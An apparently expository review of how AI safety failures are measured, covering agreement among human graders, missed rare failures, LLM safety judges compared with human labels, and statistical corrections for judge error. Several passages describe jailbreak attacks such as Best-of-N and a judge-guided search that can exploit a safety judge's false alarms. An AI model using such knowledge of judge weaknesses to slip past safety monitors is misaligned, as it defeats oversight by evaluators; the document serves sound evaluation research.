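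Crowd workers do much better when the question is simple. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers labelled 2,370 replies to harmful requests themselves and hired labellers, who first had to pass a ten-item quiz, for another 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed with 95 per cent of the labels on whether a reply was harmful. The labellers mainly had to decide whether the model had gone along with the request and could ignore whether its instructions would work, which is much easier than deciding whether a reply would help or hurt a suicidal person.

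A published kappa may be mislabelled, so it helps to check which graders it compares. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.692 between two experts who graded 270 model replies in English and Hausa. However, the kappa calculated from the paper's percentages for the automated judge against the human labels is also 0.692. The reported figure therefore probably measures the judge's agreement with people and is weak evidence of how far the two experts agreed.

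### Mistakes, sincere disagreement and majority voting

Graders sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake. The grader was tired or rushed, or misread an unclear rule, and would change the label if someone pointed this out. In other cases, graders understand the rule, read the output carefully, and still disagree about whether it is harmful. Majority voting works well for mistakes but poorly for sincere disagreement.

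If three graders each label an output correctly 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97 per cent of the time. If instead nobody makes mistakes but 40 per cent of qualified graders consider a certain reply harmful, a majority of a random panel of three will flag it 35 per cent of the time, and a majority of a panel of 101 only about 2 per cent of the time. Adding graders here makes the result more stable only by hiding the minority view.

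When Jafari and colleagues averaged their three psychiatrists' scores, overall reliability rose from 0.27 to 0.53. But if one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 because they consider a referral enough, and another gives it a 2 because it never mentions being an AI, the average is a 3 that neither would defend. Jafari and colleagues argue that choosing to average is a policy decision because it determines which errors a system makes and which users bear the risk.

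It is hard to tell from the labels alone whether graders disagree sincerely or have made careless mistakes. Jafari and colleagues point to consistent direction as evidence of sincere disagreement. Their most lenient psychiatrist scored higher than the strictest in 52 per cent of comparisons and lower in 15 per cent. The psychiatrists then gave their reasons in interviews. Having people grade the same outputs again a few weeks later would also help, because sincere judgements are more likely than careless mistakes to stay the same. The psychiatrists graded each reply only once, so the study lacks this check.

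Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated sincere differences from error either. They removed graders who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Speed is a reasonable sign of carelessness, but giving everything the same label is a weaker one. The psychiatrist who gave 92 per cent of replies a 2 had a considered reason, yet those labels would have looked almost the same as a careless grader's.

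When graders disagree by mistake, a builder can rewrite unclear rules, train graders and slow them down. More training could also hide sincere disagreement, and Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussion may produce conformity instead of independent judgement. They suggest that experts state their clinical approach before grading, and that strong disagreement should trigger human review or more cautious behaviour by the system. In the refund case, somebody at the shop can decide whether "we usually refund this" counts as a promise and write the answer into the policy, but it is much less obvious who has the authority to make that kind of decision about suicide risk.

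### People miss more when failures are rare

Graders can also agree because they have all missed the same failure. Psychologists have found in many experiments that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the first visual search experiment on it, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of trials did.

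Professional training doesn't remove the effect, which also occurs among radiologists and airport security officers, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. One explanation in that paper is that people fall into the habit of answering "nothing here" and do so too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, give a different main cause. They tested 60 people on searches in which the target appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials.

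These experiments used visual tasks, such as finding a letter among other letters, checking luggage X-rays and mammograms, or spotting road hazards (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022, *Taking prevalence effects on the road*). None of them had people grade text, so the 30 per cent miss rate shouldn't be applied directly to chat transcripts. Still, habit and a wandering mind seem just as likely to affect someone who has read 300 ordinary refund conversations in a row.

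If the shop's graders did miss 30 per cent of failures, they would find about 7 of the 10 in a random sample of 500 and estimate a failure rate of 1.4 per cent instead of 2. Finding no failures in a sample would also be weaker evidence that the failure rate is low. Majority voting could make this worse. If each grader independently catches 40 per cent of one kind of failure, a majority of three catches 35 per cent. Treating an output as suspect when any of the three flags it would catch 78 per cent, but would also produce more false alarms to review.

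We can learn little from the agreement studies about how graders behave under these conditions, because the studies' samples contained many failures. A third of the DICES labels were "unsafe", and nearly a quarter of the ratings in Bentley and colleagues' study were in the most harmful category. OpenAI picked difficult conversations for its clinicians, but estimates that only 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of ChatGPT messages show signs of each kind of crisis or dependence it studied.

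Attempts to reduce the effect have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experimental changes, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports some success with planted trials, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal across targets.

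A builder can fairly easily increase the share of failures in what graders see. Stratified sampling already does this, raising the share from 2 to about 14 per cent in the earlier refund example. The builder can also plant known failures in each batch and leave them out of the final count. Even if the planted failures don't make graders more alert, they give a direct estimate of how many failures graders miss, which agreement between graders cannot provide.

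### The toll on graders

Both options expose graders to more harmful material, which is a serious concern when they are grading threats, abuse or self-harm but a minor one when they are grading refunds. Each DICES grader read 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. At the median of two minutes per conversation, that takes nearly 12 hours. Aroyo and colleagues warned graders in the consent form that the conversations were adversarial. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians had access to their employer's mental health support and received a debriefing afterwards. These precautions are sensible, but neither study measured whether they reduced distress.

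A random sample is usually less unpleasant to grade, since most outputs are acceptable. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw only replies that an automated judge had already marked as harmful. Using a judge as a filter gives people less to read, but a larger share of it is unpleasant. Shorter sessions might reduce both the unpleasantness and the misses, if mind wandering does cause most of the misses.

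### Harms that no rubric names

The strongest argument for human grading is that people, unlike an ordinary automated judge, can recognise a harm that nobody thought to put in the grading standard. If that is right, agreement scores don't measure this benefit and may even fall because of it, since the first grader to notice a new harm will disagree with the others.

Clinicians can notice problems that a scoring form doesn't cover. One psychiatrist interviewed by Jafari and colleagues said that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Another worried about replies so cold that a person would close the chat and not try again. A rubric for single replies can easily miss both harms because they happen after the conversation ends. Bentley and colleagues' form asked clinicians only to score how realistic the simulated users were, but some volunteered that the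 users kept repeating themselves, which was a flaw in the test.

Said and Sani seem to offer more direct support, but their comparison could only reveal harms that the automated judge missed, not harms that people missed. In their sample of 270 replies, the judge passed 26 that people considered harmful, and Said and Sani describe these harms as subtle. They treated the human labels as correct by definition, so they counted the roughly ten replies that only the judge flagged as false alarms.

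Other results suggest that people often don't use this ability. The DICES form gave graders an "other" option for safety problems outside its listed categories, but the crowd majority still passed 30 per cent of conversations that an expert considered unsafe. Detailed forms like Bentley and colleagues' probably improve agreement partly by directing graders' attention to the listed items, which may leave less for anything else. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists seem to have relied on an overall impression of risk, since their scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91. An overall impression can reflect an unlisted harm, but the builder can't identify that harm from a low score alone.

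None of these studies planted harms that were missing from the rubric and counted how many graders reported them, so the argument relies on a few examples. It also depends on how the builder collects the labels. A form with only tick boxes gives graders nowhere to describe a new problem, and if only one of three graders notices it, a majority vote will discard it. A free-text field is easy to add, but somebody has to read the objections raised by only one grader before the votes are counted.

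## How far automated judges agree with human graders

Builders usually validate an automated judge by comparing its labels with people's, and in 2026 these comparisons have given very different results. In the largest, four judges did only slightly better than chance, while several smaller ones found that judges and people agreed about 90 per cent of the time. Most of these studies used replies to adversarial prompts, and the way the researchers picked those replies explains part of the difference.

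### How builders make and validate a judge

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model with written instructions. Rashid and Dasu (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks*, used one to check whether models that read images had complied with harmful requests. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the images, the request text and the reply, and asked for a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". A reply counted as unsafe only if it gave the attacker something of real use, such as workable steps. Refusals, vague generalities and incoherent text counted as safe.

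Other researchers ask for a score and choose a cut-off. Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *IndicSafeEval*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate replies in four Indian languages from 1 to 5, and counted only 4s and 5s as failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also used a five-point scale for its human labels, but counted a 3, which meant partial compliance, as harmful. A partly compliant reply can therefore raise the attack success rate in one study and lower it in another.

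A trained judge, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, is a model, usually fairly small, that its developers have fine-tuned on labelled examples. Trained judges are cheap to run, but a shop can't teach one its refund rules just by editing instructions.

*MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of models that operate Android phones, checks the phone's final state with a program and then sends only the unclear cases to a model judge. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried code alone, using a detector that searched for fixed strings of text. It marked fewer than 1 per cent of replies as unsafe and missed most of the harmful ones.

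The people who label a validation sample shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. If researchers adjusted the judge's instructions to match some human labels, they need new human labels to test it. The judge's own confidence scores can't replace human labels. Said and Sani's judge gave an average confidence of 0.99 but disagreed with people on 36 of 270 replies.

Human disagreement also limits the score a judge can get. In *Intent Laundering* (2026), pairs of human experts agreed on 82 per cent of replies, and the judge matched the majority of three experts on 90 per cent. A majority vote varies less than one person's opinion, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judge is better than the experts.

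### The coin-flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* argues that earlier validation studies tested judges on the wrong material. Adversarial prompts often produce odd, garbled or half-compliant replies, and a judge that does well on ordinary refusals and harmful answers may do badly on these.

The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400, and gave them to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters: two versions of Gemma, one of Llama and one of Qwen. They used five attack methods, the simplest of which was to send the request unchanged. StrongREJECT, a trained judge, scored every reply, and people labelled only the replies it had scored as harmful. They then compared the human labels with the verdicts of four other trained judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

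The main test used 2,746 replies, balanced so that half of those from each combination of model and attack were harmful. Always guessing "harmful" would score 50 per cent on this set. Many of the judges did little better, and their accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the reply. On replies to the plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45 per cent of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58 per cent for the larger Gemma.

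A judge can score badly just because its cut-off is in the wrong place. To check for this, the researchers calculated the chance that a judge gives a random harmful reply a higher score than a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. Guessing gives 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's replies, this chance ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so moving its cut-off would have helped very little.

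Some of the paper's numbers contradict one another. It gives the number of human labels as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one, and the two batches add up to 6,642. It also describes 1,437 harmful replies as 78 per cent of the total, when they are 22 per cent. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also reports that replies become rarer as the harm score rises. If so, nearly four out of five of StrongREJECT's flags in this set were false alarms. The judges' average accuracy over all 100 requests is 57 per cent in the text and 53 per cent in a caption, but both figures are close enough to chance for the main finding to stand.

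The audit has more serious limits than these slips. Human labellers never saw the harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, so we cannot use the audit to estimate how many failures judges miss in general. The filter also removed most of the easy cases, since StrongREJECT would rarely flag a flat refusal. The researchers filtered the replies because one attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, nearly all of them unsuccessful, and labelling those would have used up the budget.

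All four judges are also specialised models, and HarmBench's classifier is built on Llama 2, which dates from 2023, so the audit doesn't cover the large general models that many builders now use. The researchers left out proprietary models, partly because sending them harmful requests to judge often got accounts suspended. A builder who uses a commercial model to judge dangerous material may also risk suspension.

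Different standards between the judges and the labellers could explain some apparent misses by stricter judges, but are unlikely to explain the large number of harmless replies that StrongREJECT flagged. The labellers ignored whether a reply's instructions would work, and such a broad definition of harm should lead to fewer false alarms.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Polling several judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes, as the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did. The researchers measured the judges' agreement on each reply, from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement, and compared it with the human labels. On several of the 100 requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Averaging the four judges' scores also didn't bring the results clearly closer to the human ratings.

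The researchers also measured the fourth judge's accuracy on replies that the other three had got wrong. It fell from its usual level of a little over 50 per cent to 17 per cent for one judge and 30 per cent for another. If the judges' mistakes were independent, accuracy would not have fallen.

The researchers collected 971 replies that at most one of the four judges had labelled correctly. If these came from the balanced set of 2,746, they make up 35 per cent of it. If the judges' errors were independent and each judge was right 55 per cent of the time, the share would be only about 24 per cent. The excess could come from a shared tendency to flag too much, or from replies that are hard for every judge. One explanation, from earlier research that the paper cites, is that judges respond more to malicious-sounding language than to actual harmful knowledge.

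Two judges can also produce nearly the same failure rate while flagging different replies. Zhou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o label the same 250 replies. One judge flagged 21 and the other flagged 19. They agreed on 95.2 per cent of the replies (kappa 0.67), but the 12 disagreements mean that they shared only 14 flags. The second judge did not flag about a third of the replies that the first did, and the first did not flag about a quarter of those that the second did.

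### How a judge's errors inflate attack success rates

Researchers usually count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of the replies the attack obtains, so even a low false alarm rate becomes a serious problem when there are many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies, and an attack obtains 10,000 replies to a request, all harmless. The judge will raise about ten false alarms, and the attack will almost certainly count as a success. The detection formula for random samples applies here too, with a false alarm in place of a failure.

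Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts, benefits most from the judge's false alarms. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack's replies. Suppose one attack gets a flag on 90 of 100 requests and 30 per cent of its flags are real, while another gets 50 flags and 80 per cent are real. The corrected figures are 27 and 40, which reverses the ranking. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for failures that the judge missed.

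A search guided by the judge's score can also improve that score by finding harmless replies that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. One of the five attacks uses the judge's score this way. The researchers found no clear increase in human-rated harm as the attacks progressed. This is consistent with a search exploiting the judge's errors, but it's not conclusive, because people saw only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. The early replies in the sample were therefore already unusually compliant, and the filter may have hidden some real progress.

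The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22 per cent of flags are real and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that the model really failed at least once is 22 per cent with one flagged reply, 71 per cent with five and 96 per cent with 13. The judge probably makes similar mistakes on replies to the same request, so the true gain will be smaller. For an application with a few dozen flagged requests, having a person read the flagged replies is simpler and more reliable.

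They also propose restricting tests to requests that judges handle well. Keeping only the 41 easiest of the 100 raised average accuracy to 70 per cent. Some of this gain is automatic, because they chose the 41 using the same accuracy figures they then averaged. A builder who followed this advice would also stop testing for the harms that are hardest to judge, which may be the ones that most need attention.

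### Newer general models as judges

Rashid and Dasu got a much better result using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Three annotators independently labelled 375 randomly selected replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge matched their majority vote on 344 of them (91.7 per cent, with a kappa of 0.82). It missed 19 of the 240 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 12 of the 135 harmless ones. About 95 per cent of its flags were correct, compared with about 22 per cent implied for StrongREJECT.

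The judge's overall unsafe rate, 62.1 per cent, was close to the human rate of 64.0 per cent because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out. This depended on the share of replies that were unsafe. With the same error rates on the shop's refund conversations, where 2 per cent fail, the judge would report a failure rate of 10.6 per cent. Ordinary customer conversations may be easier to judge than replies to attacks, but the study can't confirm that. Even for replies to attacks, the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 15 per cent, because the study recorded only 12 false alarms.

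Zhou and colleagues used the same model as a judge and compared it on 185 replies with one human annotator, who did not see the judge's verdicts. Kappa was 0.86 for whether a reply gave usable harmful content. The researchers deliberately included extra unsafe replies, which tends to raise kappa. With a single annotator, nobody can tell how many of the disagreements were the annotator's mistakes.

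Said and Sani's figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash need recalculating before anyone compares them with these. Said and Sani report a "false negative rate" of 9.6 per cent on 270 replies and conclude that the judge misses one violation in ten. A false negative rate should be the share of harmful replies that the judge missed, but they divided 26 by all 270 replies, including the harmless ones.

The number of harmful replies can be worked out from their other figures. Their false positive rate of 3.7 per cent also appears to be a share of all 270, which makes 10 false alarms. They report a precision of 94.4 per cent, so those 10 false alarms were about 5.6 per cent of the judge's flags. A total of 177 flags, 167 of them correct, fits this, and it also reproduces their kappa of 0.692. The full table is then:

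| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 167 | 26 | 193 |
| People: acceptable | 10 | 67 | 77 |
| Total | 177 | 93 | 270 |

The judge missed 26 of 193 harmful replies (13.5 per cent) and wrongly flagged 10 of 77 acceptable ones (13.0 per cent). It was about as likely to misjudge an acceptable reply as a harmful one, although Said and Sani describe it as rarely too strict. It made fewer false alarms than misses only because the sample contained fewer acceptable replies.

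*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of answers to legal questions, reports that its judge wrongly rejected 10.8 per cent of all answers. That figure is easy to mistake for the share of answers rejected among those that people considered correct, which was 15 per cent.

### When the application changes

A judge that works on one version of an application may work less well on the next. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested assistants that carry information over from earlier tasks. The test material came from a medical practice, a university registrar and Enron. A human annotator checked the judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, on 855 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair written with the assistant's memory and the other without.

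The judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe replies (4.5 per cent) without memory and 112 of 678 (16.5 per cent) with it. Adding memory raised the share of unsafe replies from 9.7 to 20.7 per cent by the human labels, and from 13.3 to 33.6 per cent by the judge's. Both sets of labels showed that memory increased unsafe replies, but the increase was nearly twice as large by the judge's labels.

When an automated judge compares two versions of a product, its mistakes cancel out only if it makes the same mistakes on both. Adding a feature may change those mistakes, so the builder then needs some new human labels, even if the judge passed its validation last month.

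| Study and judge | Outputs | Harmful, by human labels | Agreement | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashid and Dasu: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 375 | 64% | 92% | 8% | 9% | 95% |
| Said and Sani, recalculated: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 270 | 71% | 87% | 13% | 13% | 94% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, no memory: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 855 | 10% | 95% | 5% | 5% | 69% |
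| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 855 | 21% | 87% | 1% | 17% | 61% |

The judge with the highest agreement, 95 per cent, was wrong in nearly a third of its flags, because only 10 per cent of the replies it graded were harmful. Said and Sani's judge made errors nearly three times as often on both harmful and harmless replies, yet 94 per cent of its flags were right.

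### Why the results differ so much

Llama Guard 3 was among the four judges that did badly in the audit, but it did well in another study. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared it with the consensus of two human raters on 97 replies and found 94.8 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.90. All five of its mistakes were false alarms. Because the judge was the same in both cases, the difference is probably due to the replies it graded.

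The selection of replies alone can greatly change how often a judge agrees with human graders. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 replies, of which 1,000 are harmful, 8,000 are plain refusals, and 1,000 are harmless but look compliant. A judge correctly flags 600 of the harmful replies, passes every refusal, and wrongly flags half of the compliant-looking ones. It agrees with people on 9,100 replies, or 91 per cent. If researchers remove the refusals, the same judge agrees with people on 1,100 of the remaining 2,000, or 55 per cent.

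Either figure could be reported honestly, but the lower one is the better guide when measuring an attack success rate, because only 600 of the 1,100 replies the judge flagged are harmful. Refusals don't fully explain the gap between this judge and the newer ones, since kappa on the full 10,000 replies would be only 0.52, well below what the newer judges achieved.

The number of attempts probably explains more of the gap. Rashid and Dasu scored one reply per attempt, and most of the replies in their sample were harmful. An attack that makes thousands of attempts per request and keeps every reply the judge flags will accumulate false positives, even if the judge is rarely wrong.

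Newer and larger models are probably also better judges, but none of these studies shows this directly. The obvious test is to run a current general model on the human-labelled replies from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which are public. Judges can agree with humans even on difficult cases. In *MobileWorldSafety*, the judge graded only the runs that code could not settle, and it agreed with a human expert on 70 of 76. The expert and the judge followed the same written definitions, which probably raised their agreement.

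A judge may also rate models from its own developer too leniently. Said and Sani had GPT-4o recheck 150 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts. Both judges gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same safety rate, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's replies safe, while GPT-4o rated 18 per cent safe. If the 150 replies were split evenly among three models, this gap comes from four replies, which is weak evidence of bias but still a reason to use a judge from another company.

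Agreement depends heavily on the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six general models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, judge GPT-4o-mini's replies to two sets of requests. One set asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone. The other set concerned violence, self-harm and other plainly harmful subjects.

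The six judges' verdicts on whether a reply was safe had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 for the violence set in English. For the regulated set, alpha was −0.04, no better than chance, even though pairs of judges gave the same verdict about 74 per cent of the time. The judges marked most of these replies safe, except for Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of them unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all.

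This study has no human labels, so it measures the judges' consistency, not their accuracy. When judges disagree, at least one must be wrong by any single standard, but the study doesn't show which. The violence set was also easier, because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests and the judges only had to recognise a refusal. The disagreement over regulated advice seems to be largely about policy. These judges had to decide what "safe" meant, whereas a bank that permits general information about mortgages but forbids personal recommendations can write that rule into the judge's instructions.

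Clearer instructions won't fix every error a judge makes. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read one judge's verdicts in English and Hindi, they found it was better at detecting appropriate content than omissions. A reply might predict a person's credit score without a warning, and the judge would pass it even though its instructions asked about warnings. Many application failures are omissions like this, such as a refund assistant paying without checking the customer's identity. A builder should plant some omissions in the validation sample, or check for omissions with code where possible.

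Rewording and translation can also change a verdict. In one case, a judge passed an English reply but marked its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings. Agreement among the six judges on the violence set fell from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. However, a judge can be consistent across languages and still be useless. GPT-4o-mini's safety verdict on each reply in the regulated set was the same in all six languages, apparently because it called every reply safe.

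Other evidence on language is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found a kappa of 0.92 between judge and annotator in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in text that mixed the two. They describe the judge's reliability as stable across languages, but each group had 55 to 75 replies, too few to reliably distinguish stability from a moderate decline.

Mondal and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with human graders on 100 replies in each of four languages. The attack success rate was higher under the automated judge in all four, by 8 percentage points in Bengali, 7 in Marathi, 5 in Hindi and 4 in Punjabi. They report only these totals, which can hide many mistakes that cancel out. In Rashid and Dasu's study, for example, the judge's total of harmful replies differed from the human total by 7, but 31 of its individual labels differed.

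Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the judge in Said and Sani's study of English and Hausa, where it flagged 177 replies and people flagged 193. It therefore undercounted failures in this study but overcounted them in the other, which used different instructions, languages and replies. A builder can't correct for a model's bias using a figure from someone else's validation study.

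## Correcting an automated judge with a small set of human labels

To get a trustworthy failure rate from an automated judge, a builder needs human labels for some of the outputs the judge has graded. A few hundred labels can correct the judge's failure count quite well if failures are common. When failures are rare, the correction can easily be off by more than the true number of failures, so people learn more by reading everything the judge flags and a sample of what it passes.

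The example in this section is a set of 100,000 outputs, 100 of them failures, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The judge flags 90 of the failures and 1,998 (2 per cent) of the 99,900 acceptable outputs, for a total of 2,088. The outputs stay the same throughout, and only how people and the model divide the judging changes.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Every flag is either a failure that the judge caught or a false alarm. If *p* is the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of outputs that the judge flags is therefore

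*f* = *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*).

In the example this is 0.0009 + 0.01998, or 0.02088. A builder knows *f* from running the judge and can estimate *s* and *c* from a calibration set, which leaves only *p* unknown. Solving for it gives

*p* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the false alarm rate from the flagged share, and dividing by the denominator scales the result up to allow for missed failures. Here the numerator is 0.00088 and the denominator is 0.88, so the formula gives the true prevalence of 0.001.

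The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the share of failures the judge flags minus the share of acceptable outputs it flags. If the two shares are equal, J is zero and the formula is undefined. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food-ordering agent whose automated gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Because the gate flagged failures and acceptable conversations at the same rate, zero, no correction can recover the failure rate from its flags.

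Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected figure. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, it rests on the variance

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / J²,

where *n* is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of acceptable and failing outputs in the calibration set. They simulated a judge that recognised 90 per cent of correct answers and 70 per cent of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels. Their interval contained the true accuracy about 95 per cent of the time. An interval based on the judge's raw score almost never did, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error happened to cancel out.

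### Why the correction fails for rare failures

Suppose the builder uses the calibration set to estimate specificity and gets 0.981 instead of 0.980. The corrected prevalence is then 0.00188 / 0.881, or 0.213 per cent, so the builder reports 213 failures instead of 100. If the estimate is 0.979, the corrected number of failures is negative.

A calibration set of ordinary size is too small to distinguish these values. Among 1,000 acceptable outputs, the judge will raise 20 false alarms on average, but the count could easily be anywhere from 11 to 29. One additional false alarm, or one fewer, changes the corrected total by about 114 failures, which is more than the set being evaluated contains. To reduce the uncertainty from specificity alone to plus or minus 100 failures, people would have to label about 97,000 acceptable outputs in a separate calibration set.

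Errors in sensitivity matter much less here. If the builder believes that the judge catches 80 per cent of failures when it catches 90, the corrected total is 113 instead of 100. A builder calibrating a judge for a rare failure should therefore spend most of the labels on acceptable outputs.

Even knowing the judge's long-run error rates exactly wouldn't give a precise count of failures, because the number of false alarms among 99,900 acceptable outputs varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 44. After correction, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 1 failure to about 199.

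Real calibration sets can be very small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that decides whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper are similar. It estimates the judge's specificity from 94 pairs, of which the judge got three wrong, and sets the corrected figure to zero whenever the flagged share is below 3.2 per cent. With that calibration, the builder in the example would report no failures.

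*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the judge's specificity for one catalogue from three human labels, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. The labelling form also showed people the judge's verdict, which may have biased their labels towards it and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for the luck of the draw. People label a random sample of the outputs. Let *h* be the share of the sample that people call failures, *g* the share of the sample that the judge flags, and *f*, as before, the share that the judge flags in the full set. The estimate is

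*h* + λ(*f* − *g*).

If the judge flags a larger share of the sample than of the full set, the sample probably has a higher failure rate than the full set, so the formula lowers the failure rate estimated from the human labels. The weight λ controls the size of this correction. The original method sets λ to 1, and a later version, PPI++, uses the value that minimises the variance of the estimate.

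Suppose people label 1,000 of the 100,000 outputs and find one failure, while the judge flags 25 of the same 1,000. With λ at 1, the estimate is 0.1 + (2.088 − 2.5), or −0.31 per cent, which is impossible. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the judge has graded far more outputs than people have, the best λ is close to the difference between the failure rates of flagged and passed outputs. Here that difference is 4.3 per cent minus 0.01 per cent, so λ is about 0.043 and the estimate is 0.082 per cent, or 82 failures.

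The builder doesn't need to estimate sensitivity or specificity separately. If the judge is useless, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human average. If λ is fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided the labelled outputs are a random sample of the population the builder wants to measure, not a batch of old complaints.

The next table uses Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to compare the methods for the example judge. Each figure is the variance of a method's estimate divided by the variance of the estimate from the same human labels alone, assuming unlimited automated labels. A value of 0.5 is as good as doubling the number of human labels, and a value above 1 means using the judge made the estimate less precise.

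| Prevalence | Rogan–Gladen | Original prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 2% | 1.38 | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| 0.1% | 25 | 20 | 0.96 |

When half the outputs fail, combining this judge with the human labels gives the same precision as about four and a half times as many human labels alone. When only 0.1 per cent fail, Rogan–Gladen has 25 times the variance of counting the failures in the human sample. PPI++ does not increase the variance, but it makes 1,000 human labels only as precise as about 1,040 would be without the judge. At that prevalence most of the judge's flags are false alarms, so a flag is weak evidence that an output failed.

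### Interval widths in published tests

Chen and colleagues prove that Rogan–Gladen never has a lower variance than the original prediction-powered inference in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight matches the most efficient estimator available. They tested the methods on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and the calibration labels were people's choices on a random tenth of each dataset.

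The 90 per cent intervals for one model's win rate averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with the original method and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. The calibration sets held only about 41 to 49 human labels, but by the standard formula those labels alone would give a narrower interval, 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and seem to have added little or nothing to the human labels.

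Lee and colleagues also compared using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate a judge with Rogan–Gladen against simply averaging the labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 per cent before calibration can do better, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

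The same condition is much harder to meet when failures are rare. The example judge would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 50 acceptable outputs to about 1 in 1,400 before the Rogan–Gladen correction beat plain human sampling.

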